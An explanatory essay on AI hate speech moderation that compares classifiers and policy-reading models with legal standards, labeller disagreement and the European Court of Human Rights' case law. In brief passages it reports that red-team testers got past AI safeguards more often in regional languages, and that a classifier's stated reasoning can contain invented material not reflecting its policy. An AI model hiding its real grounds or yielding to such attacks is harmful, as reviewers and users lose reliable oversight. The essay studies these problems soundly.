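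The researchers also asked two of the models whether the posts violated irrelevant or non-existent sections of the criminal code. A model that followed the instruction would always answer no, giving a kappa of about 0. But when they named a section without quoting it, Command R+ scored up to 0.52 for the wrong sections and only 0.32 for the right one. It was evidently judging whether a post sounded hateful, whatever law the question mentioned. When they quoted the irrelevant sections, its scores fell to between 0.03 and 0.07. Qwen 2 still scored between 0.16 and 0.34, so quoting a definition doesn't ensure that a model applies it.

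Von Cossel (2026), in *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*, tested a stricter arrangement on the 1,000 German posts. A language model answered each legal question separately, and an ordinary program combined the answers, so the model couldn't skip a condition. The same models were also given the law, the definitions and the logic in one long prompt. When Mistral Large used the long prompt, 49% of the posts it flagged were punishable, compared with 86% when it answered the questions separately. For GPT-4o, the share rose from 34% to 83%.

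The models still labelled posts differently. With identical questions, DeepSeek V3 found 91% of the punishable posts and GPT-5 mini only 14%. One mistaken "no" to a required question clears a post, so a model that tends to answer "no" misses many. Von Cossel is affiliated with the company behind the method, and his main test left out 132 posts, probably among the hardest, on which the two laypeople had disagreed. On a smaller set that an expert had labelled, the highest precision (the share of flagged posts that were punishable) was 62%, but that set contained only nine punishable posts.

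Careful lawyers can also derive different questions from related laws. Von Cossel discusses a post saying that ethnic Germans deserved to be wiped out. He concludes that it isn't punishable, because German law requires words capable of disturbing the public peace and, on his reading, an attack on the majority doesn't threaten that peace in the necessary way. The Framework Decision lets states add a condition about public order, but Zufall and colleagues left that condition out of their questions, so under their version the post would be punishable as incitement to violence against a national group.

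### Legal experts with the law in front of them

In *Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums*, Luo, Bhambhoria and colleagues (2023) collected eleven definitions from Canadian criminal law, four Canadian human rights codes and the policies of five social media platforms. Ten law students labelled posts from existing collections of hateful and toxic text as violating a definition, not violating it, or unclear. At least three students labelled each post, and the majority vote decided its label.

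The students found that only 22 of the 488 posts violated any of the eleven definitions, and they marked 28 as unclear. Thirty of the posts came from two collections that focus on implicit or context-dependent hate. Sixteen of these were labeled hateful in the collections, but the students found no violation in any of the 30. In one post, the writer asked why anyone would lend money to a person who could be deported at will. The researchers considered this discriminatory but not hate speech in the legal sense. Labels from a general hate speech dataset are therefore a poor guide to what is unlawful.

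The study also tested the models of the time. GPT-4 did best, but its explanations were often wrong. For example, it flagged a post describing women as objects one could buy for violating the Canadian law against advocating genocide. *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026), on detecting criminal defamation in German posts, describes current systems as only partly able to meet legal thresholds. But the studies it cites for this are from 2025 or earlier, so they provide little evidence about the newest models.

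In Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024), *Hate Speech According to the Law*, three people with training in criminal law, criminology or European law judged 100 posts under the laws of Greece, Italy and the United Kingdom. An earlier project had labelled all the posts as hateful towards women or immigrants. The three experts' agreement, measured by average kappa, was 0.19 for Greek law, 0.42 for Italian law and 0.43 for UK law. Only four posts were judged prosecutable by all three under Greek law, nine under Italian law and eight under UK law.

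One of the posts read "Deport them all! #BuildThatWall". Two experts thought that the words didn't necessarily show a racial motive. The third judged the post prosecutable, given its timing, the political climate and the reference to the US-Mexico border wall. Korre and colleagues don't call either reading wrong, but point out that the experts had no instruction on whether to take the political background into account. A guideline could have settled that and would probably have brought the experts' judgments closer together without changing the definition of hate speech.

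### When everyone agrees on the wrong label

High agreement shows that labellers apply a rule the same way, but the rule may be bad. Suppose a policy treats every use of a certain slur as hateful. Two labellers who follow it could agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1, and still mislabel every post in which a gay man uses the word affectionately about himself. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) found that Llama Guard 3 assigned largely the same harm categories to reclaimed uses of slurs as to derogatory ones.

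Models can make similar mistakes with people who oppose hate. In the tests by Melis and colleagues, the models did worst on sentences that quote a hateful remark in order to condemn it. Llama 3, the best of the three, got 93.75% of them wrong. Several models could give the deaf campaigner's complaint the same label, hateful, because it contains the insult she is complaining about.

Disagreement can also show who notices a harm. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which young adults and people who identify as LGBTQ+ were more likely than others to rate random comments as toxic. They also cite studies in which labellers who were not Black were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. A majority may therefore overlook something that hurts a minority or condemn a minority's ordinary way of speaking, and deciding labels by majority vote hides both problems.

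Low agreement is not good in itself. A labeller may disagree because of their experience, or because they were tired or misread a slang word, and the agreement score doesn't distinguish between these causes. Users can also fairly complain if the decision on their post depends on who happened to label similar ones. A developer that wants to enforce one policy should try to write a guideline that people can apply consistently. But it should also have people from the affected groups check the guideline and a sample of the labels, because the agreement score can't detect a mistake that all the labellers share.

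### Keeping the disagreement

Developers can also keep labellers' disagreement in the training data. With soft labels, a post that three of five labellers call hateful gets the value 0.6, whereas a majority vote would record it as hateful. The classifier learns to predict the split. Korre and colleagues similarly combined their three experts' judgements into four grades, from "not prosecutable", when no expert would prosecute, to "prosecutable", when all three would.

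*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) tested the idea on HateXplain, a dataset in which 42.6% of the disagreement between labellers was about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive. The study compared a classifier trained on majority votes with one trained on soft labels and one that modelled each labeller separately. Neither alternative was more accurate than the majority-vote classifier on the borderline posts, though accuracy is hard to interpret when people disagree about the right answer. But the classifier that modelled each labeller had lower average confidence in its mistakes on these posts, at 0.495 compared with 0.710 for the majority-vote classifier. That could help a developer decide which posts to send to a person.

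Labellers account for most of the cost. Röttger and colleagues estimate that capturing a representative range of views on a post requires dozens of people, if not hundreds. One project they cite obtained labels from 641 people, but for only 15 examples. Experts are slower. The three in Korre and colleagues' study each spent about seven hours judging 100 posts under the three laws, after three hours of reading. At that rate, judging 10,000 posts would take the three of them about 2,100 hours in total.

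The developer also has to decide whose views to collect, and what share of labellers must object before the system removes a post. If a fifth of labellers call a post hateful, but that fifth includes nearly everyone from the group it attacks, a soft label of 0.2 will make the post look almost harmless.

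## Can an AI model apply an open standard as a court does?

A conventional classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples what the posts that people marked as hateful have in common. It isn't given the category policy, and a developer can't instruct it to consider the speaker's position or the mood in the country. Changing the policy means new labels and new training. A policy-reading classifier takes written instructions, so a developer could give it the Court's factors to weigh instead of a definition. Whether a model can apply an open standard is therefore now a practical question.

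### A classifier that takes the policy as an input

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a classifier that reads a written policy and labels content according to it. Anyone can download and modify it. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a developer can read the model's reasoning, rewrite the policy and try again without retraining the model. OpenAI first developed the approach for an internal tool, Safety Reasoner. It gave a model policies and content to label, and rewarded it when its labels matched those of human experts.

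OpenAI measured the models with the F1 score, which is calculated from precision and recall (the share of policy-breaking items that the system flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A system that flags 30 comments, 28 of them correctly, and misses another 22 hateful ones has a precision of 93% and a recall of 56%, so its F1 score is 70%. According to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model had an F1 score of 82.9% on a moderation dataset that OpenAI published in 2022, and 79.3% on ToxicChat, the set of real chatbot conversations. The ToxicChat score is far above the one Google measured for OpenAI's older moderation service, though the two companies' tests may not be directly comparable. The general model from which OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard scored 80.4% and 76.7%, so it already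 had most of the ability before the special training.

These scores show that the model can apply policies much as OpenAI's labellers and the creators of ToxicChat did. They are weaker evidence of how it handles complicated policies. In a harder internal test, OpenAI gave models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if every label was right. The larger model was correct 46.3% of the time and Safety Reasoner 52.2%.

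OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, especially on complex risks. It also says that reasoning takes time and computing power, which makes it hard to check everything on a large platform. OpenAI therefore uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content that may matter, and Safety Reasoner reviews only that content. Even so, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power in some of OpenAI's launches.

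Because gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning, it looks more like a court than earlier classifiers did. *Policy Over Purpose* points out that ShieldGemma, which also reads a policy, returns only probabilities, so a developer can't see which words led to a flag. But OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy it received. The Court defers to national judges who give careful reasons, but a developer who deferred to a model on the same grounds would need some evidence that the stated reasons had produced the label.

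### Does the label follow the policy?

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of this. The researchers, most of them at ByteDance, used language models to write 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots, in areas such as discrimination, defamation and privacy. Each conversation came with three policies. The first contained about 16 rules that a reader could apply one by one. The second added exceptions that can excuse a breach and conditions that can make a rule stricter. The third had a similar structure but used invented concepts, so that a model couldn't rely on prior knowledge of safety. Each model tested had to list exactly the rules that the conversation broke, usually five to seven.

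| Model and method | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | With invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |

An exact match is a strict test because one wrong rule out of 16 counts as a complete failure. On the independent rules, GPT-5.5's mistakes made up only 10.3% of all the rules that either it or the answer key listed. The answer key came from a vote among language models, although human experts agreed with more than 90% of the labels they checked. OpenAI has also released stronger models since. But gpt-oss-safeguard's fall from 38.6% to 2.0% is too large for these caveats to explain. The model could apply single rules moderately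 well but almost never worked out how a whole set of them fitted together.

The model recovered most of the loss when it judged one rule at a time, with the relevant exceptions and conditions already sorted for it. Von Cossel found something similar when he split a German law into separate questions. This is awkward for anyone who wants to copy the Court, which insists that the interplay of the factors decides a case. A developer can ask a model about the speaker, the audience and the words separately, but then has to combine the answers, and a formula for combining them would be a fixed rule.

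Models often matched a keyword without checking who was speaking or whether the speaker agreed with the statement. GPT-5.5, for example, sometimes treated a remark as the chatbot's own view when the chatbot had only attributed it to someone else or had denied it. The same error would affect the deaf campaigner who quotes an insult. Models also applied exceptions after seeing one suitable phrase and overlooked other facts that ruled them out. In the tests by Melis and colleagues, smaller models answered consistently when asked the same question three times, but generally less so when the hate speech definition contained an exception.

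Another worry is that a model may apply its own standard of hate speech regardless of the policy it is given. In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) first asked two small general-purpose models to decide, without a policy, whether to remove or allow each of 500 posts. They then gave the models a looser policy, which prohibited only explicit dehumanisation, and a stricter one, which prohibited all slurs and offensive language. The models reversed 50.9% and 73.4% of their removals under the looser policy, and 48.0% and 58.1% of their decisions to allow a post under the stricter one.

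The study probably exaggerates the problem by treating every unchanged decision as resistance. It appears to count all the posts a model had first allowed as conflicting with the stricter policy, but the original labellers had marked 150 of the 500 posts as neither hateful nor offensive. A model that kept allowing those was following the policy. The study also reports a deterioration after the researchers fine-tuned one of the models on examples of the stricter policy, but the result looks more like success. The model reversed at least three quarters of its decisions on the hateful and offensive posts it had first allowed, and only 5.1% of those on the harmless ones.

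The concern is reasonable, and developers of newer classifiers share it. *SingGuard* (2026), a classifier for text and images, notes that putting a new policy in the prompt does not guarantee a new judgment. Its developers therefore trained it on the same content under different policies, working out the correct label for each policy, so that it couldn't succeed by memorising which content is bad. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) is a similar attempt for images, and its tests found that existing models often recognise risky content but don't reliably follow a changed policy. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) trains and tests a classifier under five policies, because earlier benchmarks had used only one.

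All these tests need a correct answer for each item. But an open standard often allows several defensible answers, as the Icelandic judges showed. A test of whether a model can apply one would have to measure something other than agreement with a single correct answer, such as whether the model changes its answer for good reasons when a fact changes.

### Reasoning from earlier cases

Courts make open standards more predictable partly by following their earlier decisions. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, propose that AI developers do the same, alongside general principles. They demonstrated the process with questions that people might ask a chatbot about the law:

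1. They collected 33 starting cases, many from an online forum for legal advice. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells user data asks about legal strategy.
2. In six workshops, 20 legal experts discussed which kinds of answer would be appropriate and which facts affected their view. For the game company, these included whether any players were children and whether advertisers also collected data.
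3. GPT-4 wrote new versions of each case by varying one of those facts. In one version the advertisers collect nothing, in another they collect data separately, and in a third they share it with the company.
4. Members of the public would then rate five types of response to each case, from a refusal to a detailed answer, and correct cases that made no sense.

An AI system could then look up similar cases when it has to decide a new one. The paper describes how to build the collection but doesn't test whether a model that uses it makes better decisions. Chen and Zhang's *Case Law Grounding* (2024) takes a related approach and uses earlier decisions as precedents for new decisions by both people and AI.

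The third step would suit hate speech well. A developer could start with Lilliendahl's comment and vary the Court's factors one at a time, so that the same words come from a party leader, appear in a leaflet for schoolchildren, or are sent in a private message. People would judge each version, and the developer could check whether a model's answers changed between the same versions as theirs. That would test whether the model uses the factors or only reacts to the slurs.

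*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), whose author has since begun working with researchers who develop the method, gives the main argument for it, which is that people can often agree on a particular case when they can't agree on a principle or on what it means. The judges in *Vejdeland* agreed on the outcome but for different reasons, so the outcome alone gives a model little guidance on how to judge a leaflet handed to adults in the street.

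A model that consults past cases would also repeat any flaws in them. When judging an insult to a minority, it would find in *Féret* that contempt can be enough for punishment, but in *Savva Terentyev* that it should check whether violence was likely. Unless someone decided which precedent governs which kind of case, the model would follow whichever one happened to share the most words with the new case, and so reproduce the inconsistency that Sottiaux found in the Strasbourg case law.

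### Telling the model how to interpret a rule

Lawyers also have conventions for reading unclear texts. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these conventions would help models agree. The researchers took 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude, a list used to train the model, and reworded them as rules for chatbot responses. They then asked five openly available models whether responses in real conversations complied.

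For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "clearly recognize" a right to equality and protection against discrimination, this happened in more than 85%. Part of the reason is probably that most conversations have nothing to do with equality, so whether a response such as a recipe complies depends on how one interprets the rule.

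The researchers measured disagreement by entropy. If *p* is the share of interpreters who give a particular answer, then

D = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where the sum covers all the answers. With two possible answers, D is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when they split evenly. If one interpreter in twelve dissents, it is about 0.41.

He and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to tell all five models to use the same method of interpretation, such as reading the rule narrowly or reading it broadly in line with its purpose. They tested twelve methods on the five rules that had caused the most disagreement. For every rule, the models disagreed the most, or nearly the most, when they were given no method, but no single method was reliably the best. This remedy resembles the Court's demand that national judges interpret criminal offences narrowly, and a developer could easily add the same instruction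 to a hate policy.

The second remedy was to rewrite the rule. One model proposed new wordings, another judged conversations under each wording using the twelve methods in turn, and the researchers kept wordings that reduced the disagreement. One rule originally required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. After the researchers changed it to require that a response not "promote or condone" them, average entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027. Four other rules improved almost as much.

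Most of the seven people who checked the selected revisions saw no substantial change of meaning. But the torture rule clearly did change substantially, because the old wording required the chatbot to speak out and the new wording lets it stay silent. A pancake recipe now plainly complies, which explains much of the improvement, but so does a neutral reply to a user who praises slavery. As He and colleagues acknowledge, consistency doesn't guarantee that a rule still does what its author intended. A single model also played all twelve interpreters in this part of the study, so the results don't show that different models would agree on the new wording.

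The method may be most useful to developers for finding vague terms. A developer who had several models apply a hate policy, using several methods of interpretation, would quickly see that the results differ more over "demeaning" than over "disability". A person could then decide whether to define the term, add examples, or leave it open on purpose.

### Judgment within firm limits

Some developers already rely on open standards for their models' general behaviour, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which OpenAI published in October 2026, argues that models must be able to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". The revised Model Spec centres on five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human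 agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of an action. A new section explains how a model should use context, such as earlier conversations, to understand what a person wants.

This looks rather like the Court's order of questions. Article 17 removes the worst speech from consideration, and judges weigh everything else in context. In the Spec, firm boundaries come first and the model uses judgment within them. Mowshowitz (2026), in the commentary *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that the "red line" principles did not change in the revision. Below them are principles that a user can explicitly override and guidelines that are only weak defaults.

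The resemblance is limited. A firm boundary is useful because a model can apply it without weighing anything, but Article 17 is rather open, as the Court's different treatment of Norwood and Féret showed. The two systems also weigh different things. A user can switch off some of the Spec's principles, whereas nobody in a Strasbourg case can tell the judges to ignore a factor. The Spec is also founded on the intent of the people the model works for. The target of a hateful text is usually someone outside the conversation, who is considered only through the values of minimising harm and acting with care.

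Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many examples added to the Spec have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. An open standard depends heavily on its examples, and the useful ones are where two values conflict.

In the original method for training a model on Anthropic's constitution, as He and colleagues describe it, a model criticised an answer using one principle drawn at random, revised the answer, and repeated the process with another principle. Later a model compared pairs of answers, again using one random principle at a time. Many of the principles were open standards, such as choosing what a wise, ethical and polite person would say. But the model never had to weigh them against each other in a single decision, and that weighing is central to the contextual approach.

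According to Mowshowitz, the current constitution emphasises character and virtue, while the Spec still consists of principles and rules of action. Character may help a model handle a case nobody foresaw, but it is harder to use as a standard for moderation. A user whose post is removed needs something more specific to argue about, such as the Court's factors.

### Three texts under a definition and under the Court's factors

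Suppose a developer defines content as hateful if it demeans, stereotypes or threatens people because of their race, ethnicity, religion, disability, sex, sexual orientation or gender identity. The definition has no exceptions, and the developer applies it to Lilliendahl's comment, Terentyev's comment and a poster from Moldova.

The satirical poster comes from *National Youth Council of Moldova*, a case in which a youth organisation wanted to put it on a billboard for an anti-discrimination campaign. According to the European Court of Human Rights' summary, the local authorities objected that the cartoons of Roma and disabled people were "not representative of their place in society". The judges replied that satire is a form of artistic expression that exaggerates and distorts reality to provoke, and they found no hate speech or intolerance towards Roma.

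To apply the definition in *Lilliendahl*, a classifier has to establish only that the words refer to homosexual people and are demeaning. A classifier that can recognise Icelandic slurs could establish both, and it would label the comment hateful. The Court also considered that Lilliendahl was a private individual, was taking part in a debate about schools, hadn't addressed children, and had received a small fine. It concluded that Iceland was entitled to punish him. The two results are consistent, although the Court might also have accepted an acquittal.

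Police officers are not on the definition's list, so Terentyev's comment isn't hateful under it, and a classifier doesn't have to decide whether he meant the ovens literally. A separate policy on threats would have to address that. The Court instead reached its result by considering the metaphor, the small readership, the duty of the police to tolerate criticism and the absence of any real danger to officers.

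**The poster.** Read literally, the definition covers cartoons that stereotype Roma and disabled people, so applying it would repeat the Moldovan officials' mistake. The developer could add an exception for content that clearly opposes prejudice, but a classifier would then need to detect the irony as well as recognise the groups. Gpt-oss-safeguard couldn't process the drawings because it reads only text, and a written description of them might well leave out the irony.

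With that exception, the definition gives an answer compatible with the Court's in all three cases and requires far fewer facts. But this agreement depends on the particular facts of those cases. If Terentyev had posted his comment during a riot, to a large following, with the names and addresses of two officers, the definition would still classify it as not hateful. The Court would very probably decide differently, because the lack of identifiable victims and of real danger was central to its ruling. Similarly, if a nationalist party had put up the same Moldovan cartoons without the campaign's message, the exception would no longer apply. A classifier could detect this only if its input showed that the message was missing or who had paid for the billboard.

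| Fact | Does the definition need it? | Does the Court consider it? | Would a classifier have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group attacked | Yes | Yes | Usually, from the content |
| The meaning of the words or drawings | Yes | Yes | Often, but it may miss slang, metaphor or satire |
| The speaker's purpose | Only for the exception | Often | Only as far as the content reveals it |
| The speaker's position | No | Yes | Only if the platform supplies it |
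| The event or debate that prompted the statement | No | Yes | Only if someone includes it |
| The size and kind of audience | No | Yes | A social network may know; a chatbot developer usually doesn't |
| The danger of violence | No | Sometimes | Rarely |
| The penalty | No | Yes | No, unless the developer includes the planned action |
| The quality of the national courts' reasoning | No | Yes | No equivalent |

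A developer can fill some of these gaps. A social network could give the model the article that a comment replies to, the number of followers and the type of account. A chatbot could ask its user what a text is for, though the user may lie. But a model may react to this added context without giving each fact the weight that a judge would. *To Jev or Not?* cites research in which models' hate speech labels changed with geographical cues and with the persona that the researchers had assigned to the model.

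Telling a model to weigh facts it doesn't have could make its decisions worse. If a model sees only Terentyev's comment and must answer yes or no, it has to either ignore the risk to the officers or guess at it. Its written reasons might then discuss that risk confidently, and a developer reading them couldn't easily tell that the model had no information about it. The policy should therefore also let the model answer that it can't decide without a specific fact, which it names, and the developer needs a person or a database that can supply that fact.

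## Should the line differ from country to country?

Leaving a term undefined and letting different authorities decide what it means are separate choices, but they are easy to confuse here because the Court does both. It has no exhaustive definition of hate speech, and through the margin of appreciation it accepts that two states may draw the line in different places. If it abolished the margin and weighed every factor itself, it would still have no definition. A developer could leave the word "hateful" undefined and have one team in California interpret it for the whole world, or it could give every country its own fixed definition.

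### Why the Court leaves room for national differences

The classic explanation is in *Handyside v. the United Kingdom* (1976), which concerned a publisher convicted over a book for schoolchildren that had a frank section on sex. The Court reasoned that national authorities, through their "direct and continuous contact with the vital forces of their countries", are usually better placed than an international judge to decide whether a restriction is needed. It also found that European states had no uniform conception of morals for it to apply.

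Both reasons apply to hate speech. An Icelandic judge knows how contemptuous *kynvilla* sounds, while most judges in Strasbourg depend on a translation. States also differ on genocide denial, Nazi symbols and which groups the law should name, though they generally punish incitement to racial hatred.

The margin of appreciation is wider on questions of morals and religion, where states agree least. It is also wider when a state chooses how to protect people, whether through criminal law, civil claims or administrative penalties, as long as the protection works. It is narrower for political speech and debate on matters of public interest. Many hate speech cases have some features that widen the margin and others that narrow it, so the Court can seldom decide them on the margin alone, without examining how the national courts reasoned.

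### Who could decide for an AI system?

The simplest arrangement is one global policy. Users who write across borders then have only one policy to read, and no government can easily obtain an exception. A global policy can also address local concerns. For example, Meta and YouTube both list caste as a protected characteristic (Alkiviadou, 2025, *Moderating Hate or Moderating Rights?*), although caste matters mainly in South Asia and its diaspora. But someone still has to choose the policy, and people everywhere else have to live with it.

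A developer could instead set a common core and let local experts or authorities add to it, for example with slang, banned symbols or further protected groups. This comes closest to the Convention system, in which all states must guarantee people the same minimum protection but write their own laws.

The developer could instead leave the policy to whoever deploys the model. A newspaper in Reykjavik could instruct a classifier that reads a written policy to remove slurs against gay people, and an interior ministry could instruct the same classifier to remove insults to the police. If they run the model on their own computers, its developer may never learn of either policy. Deployers would then have the latitude that states have under the margin of appreciation, without a court to review how they use it.

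### Do people in different countries disagree about hate?

Local policies make sense only if judgments of hatefulness vary between countries. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, tested this with a dataset, CREHate. They took 980 posts from an existing, mostly North American collection and gathered another 600 from Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa. Five people from each of those countries and five from the United States labelled every post, and each country's label was the one most of its five people chose.

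Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) did much the same with memes in *Multi3Hate*, translating them so that people in five countries could judge them in their own languages. In both studies, the labellers first read the United Nations' definition of hate speech and some examples.

| | CREHate | Multi3Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 1,580 English posts | 300 memes in five languages |
| Countries | Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa, United States | China, Germany, India, Mexico, United States |
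| Items on which all five countries agreed | 56.2% | 44% |
| Average agreement between two countries | 78.8% | 74% |
| Closest pair | Australia and Britain, 83.7% | Germany and United States, 78% |
| Furthest pair | Singapore and South Africa, 74.0% | India and United States, 67% |
| Agreement between random groups of labellers | 81% | 79% |

The last row matters most. To obtain it, the researchers ignored nationality, repeatedly drew two random groups of five labels for each item and compared the groups' majority votes. In CREHate, the random groups disagreed on about 19% of the posts, and pairs of countries disagreed on about 21%. Nationality therefore made a real but small difference on average. Most of the disagreement would have existed anyway, because people within each country also disagreed a lot. The gap is larger for some pairs. For example, Americans and Indians agreed on memes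 12 percentage points less often than random groups did.

Some of these differences come from local knowledge. One meme read "just in time for new year in cologne", and only the German labellers called it hateful. It alludes to New Year's Eve 2015, after which people in Cologne filed about 1,200 criminal complaints, nearly half of them for sexual offences. A dispute over refugee policy followed. Someone who has never heard of that night can't tell whom the joke is about.

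Other differences are about values. Agreement was lowest on memes about transgender people, at 61% on average and only 42% between the United States and China. Those figures probably rest on about 20 memes, since this was one topic out of 15, but the gap is large. Bui and colleagues asked seven people with ties to both India and the United States to explain the disagreements between those two countries. More than half of the explanations concerned sensitivity about minorities or social norms, and only 5% concerned language errors.

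A single label for a country can also hide disagreement within it. In CREHate, one post complained that Malays had a "holier than thou" attitude. The Australian and British labellers called it hateful, but the Singaporean labellers did not. Malays are a minority in Singapore. The Singaporean labellers may have understood the remark better than outsiders, or most of them may have belonged to the Chinese majority. Lee and colleagues did not compare ethnic groups within countries, so we can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

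It is also unclear how much of the disagreement would remain with better instructions. Neither cross-country study used a detailed guideline like the one that sharply raised agreement in Röttger and colleagues' experiment. In CREHate, sarcasm appeared to be the most common reason for disagreement, and a single guideline with examples might help with that in every country.

### What differs, and what models make of it

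More recent work suggests that some parts of hate speech vary more than others. Ferrara (2026), in *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals*, compared online hate in English, Chinese and Malay in Singapore. On a scale where 0 means that language makes no difference, the target group scored 0.25, the moral reasons behind the hatred 0.08 and the emotions 0.07. People writing in the three languages hated different groups, but in much the same way. If that holds elsewhere, a developer could write one description of dehumanising language and rely on local experts mainly for the groups and the words used for them. However, the study examined the hate that people write, not what they consider hateful. It also used language models to label the data, and they agreed so poorly on how much hate there was (a kappa of about 0.42) that Ferrara treats the relative patterns as the main result.

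*When Does Hate Transfer?* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2026) compared 14 languages to test whether training data in one language can support hate speech detection in another. Measurable factors did not fully explain when this worked. Shared cultural cues may explain some of the remaining cases, but this is only the researchers' hypothesis.

Without local input, a model is unlikely to be neutral. Bui and colleagues tested five models that read images and text, in 50 combinations of model, language and form of input. In 42 of them, the model's labels were closest to the American ones, and translating the instructions into another country's language did not remove this bias. Naming the country did not help either. When Lee and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether each post was hateful "in Singapore", its agreement with the Singaporean labels fell from 74.7% to 73.3%. They used a 2023 model and gave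 it no background on Singapore, but developers still shouldn't assume that adding a country's name to the prompt creates a local policy.

A single policy may also protect people unequally because of language alone. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) describes a 2025 exercise in which Singapore had testers attack AI systems in ten languages across nine Asia-Pacific countries. The testers got past the safeguards more often in regional languages than in English. Better data and testing can close that gap without moving the line.

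### What developers and MLCommons do about locality

OpenAI has chosen a common core with local variants. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes a pilot version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia and sets limits on what such versions may change. The "red lines" in the Model Spec, which rule out enabling persecution or mass surveillance, among other things, apply everywhere. In its own products, OpenAI allows localisation to affect language or tone but not the substance or balance of facts. If the law requires ChatGPT to omit something, it is supposed to tell the user what type of information is missing and why.

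These limits are clearer about facts than about hate speech. Suppose a government asked for a version whose hate category did not cover sexual orientation. OpenAI could agree without changing any facts or omitting anything from an answer. Agreeing might still break the red line against "targeted or scaled exclusion", but that phrase is about as open to interpretation as anything in the Court's case-law.

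MLCommons' AILuminate test originally applied one safety policy everywhere, but MLCommons is now moving towards local standards. According to its *Expanding AILuminate*, it is adapting its 12 hazard categories for each region, not just translating them. MLCommons' *The Performance and Representation Gap* (2026) explains that regional partners define acceptable risk for their own cultures within a shared framework.

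*Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) presents the first large result, a set of 6,448 prompts from Bangladesh, India, Korea, Pakistan, Singapore and Taiwan. Each prompt pairs a short text with an image. In one, the user asks whether to give a clock as a present. In Chinese, "giving a clock" sounds almost like "attending a funeral". Three local people rate each sampled answer separately for safety and cultural appropriateness. An answer that encourages the user to give the clock is safe but culturally inappropriate.

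That separation is useful for hate speech too, because it lets a developer record that a remark breaks a local taboo without treating it as dangerous. The Court similarly distinguishes speech that offends from speech that a state may punish. Another 2026 benchmark, *XL-SafetyBench*, tested 37 models on 5,500 cases from ten country-language pairings. It found that a model's resistance to attacks did not always match its cultural awareness, which supports reporting the two separately.

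The local raters don't represent everyone in their country. Parrish and colleagues report that the Hindi and Tamil groups in India had four members each, all Hindu, though the English-language group was more mixed. A panel of Hindus is a weak authority on whether a remark about Muslims is hateful. One participant in *Think Outside the Data* (2025), a study of moderation in languages with little training data, said, "It matters who is defining hate speech," and that applies within countries as well as between them.

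### The legal line already varies

In the European Union, a company can't have a single legal line on hate speech. Article 3(h) of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online intermediaries, defines "illegal content" as information that does not comply with EU law or with the law of any member state, provided that the national law complies with EU law. The Act doesn't define hate speech and relies instead on other laws, whose definitions differ.

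The Framework Decision sets a common minimum only for racist and xenophobic speech. In August 2025 Alkiviadou found that the EU had still not extended it to sex, sexual orientation or gender identity. A comment like Lilliendahl's can therefore be a crime in one member state and lawful in another. Alkiviadou also warns that protecting some groups and not others leads to what the American law professor Eugene Volokh calls "censorship envy", in which the groups left out ask why the law suppresses speech that offends other groups but not speech that offends them.

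A social network can deal with some of this by hiding a post in one country and leaving it up in the rest. The Act encourages this, since official orders to act against illegal content should reach no further than necessary. This is harder for a chatbot developer, which may know roughly where a user is but not where the user will publish the output. A user could lawfully generate a picture containing a swastika in one country and then post it on a German blog, where it may be illegal.

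### When local latitude serves repression

The strongest reason against letting the line differ by country is that governments may use their own lines to silence critics and leave minorities unprotected. Russia did both through the phrase "membership of a social group" in Article 282 of its Criminal Code, which punished incitement to hatred on that ground as well as sex, race, religion and several others. In July 2008 a court convicted Savva Terentyev under that article for his comment about police officers, whom it treated as a social group.

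In the same month, investigators in Tambov considered an interview in which the regional governor had said that homosexuals "must be torn to pieces". According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Nepomnyashchiy and Others v. Russia* (2023), the investigators refused to open a case because their experts said homosexuals were not a social group. The experts also found no call to violence, partly because the governor had not named any social group as a target.

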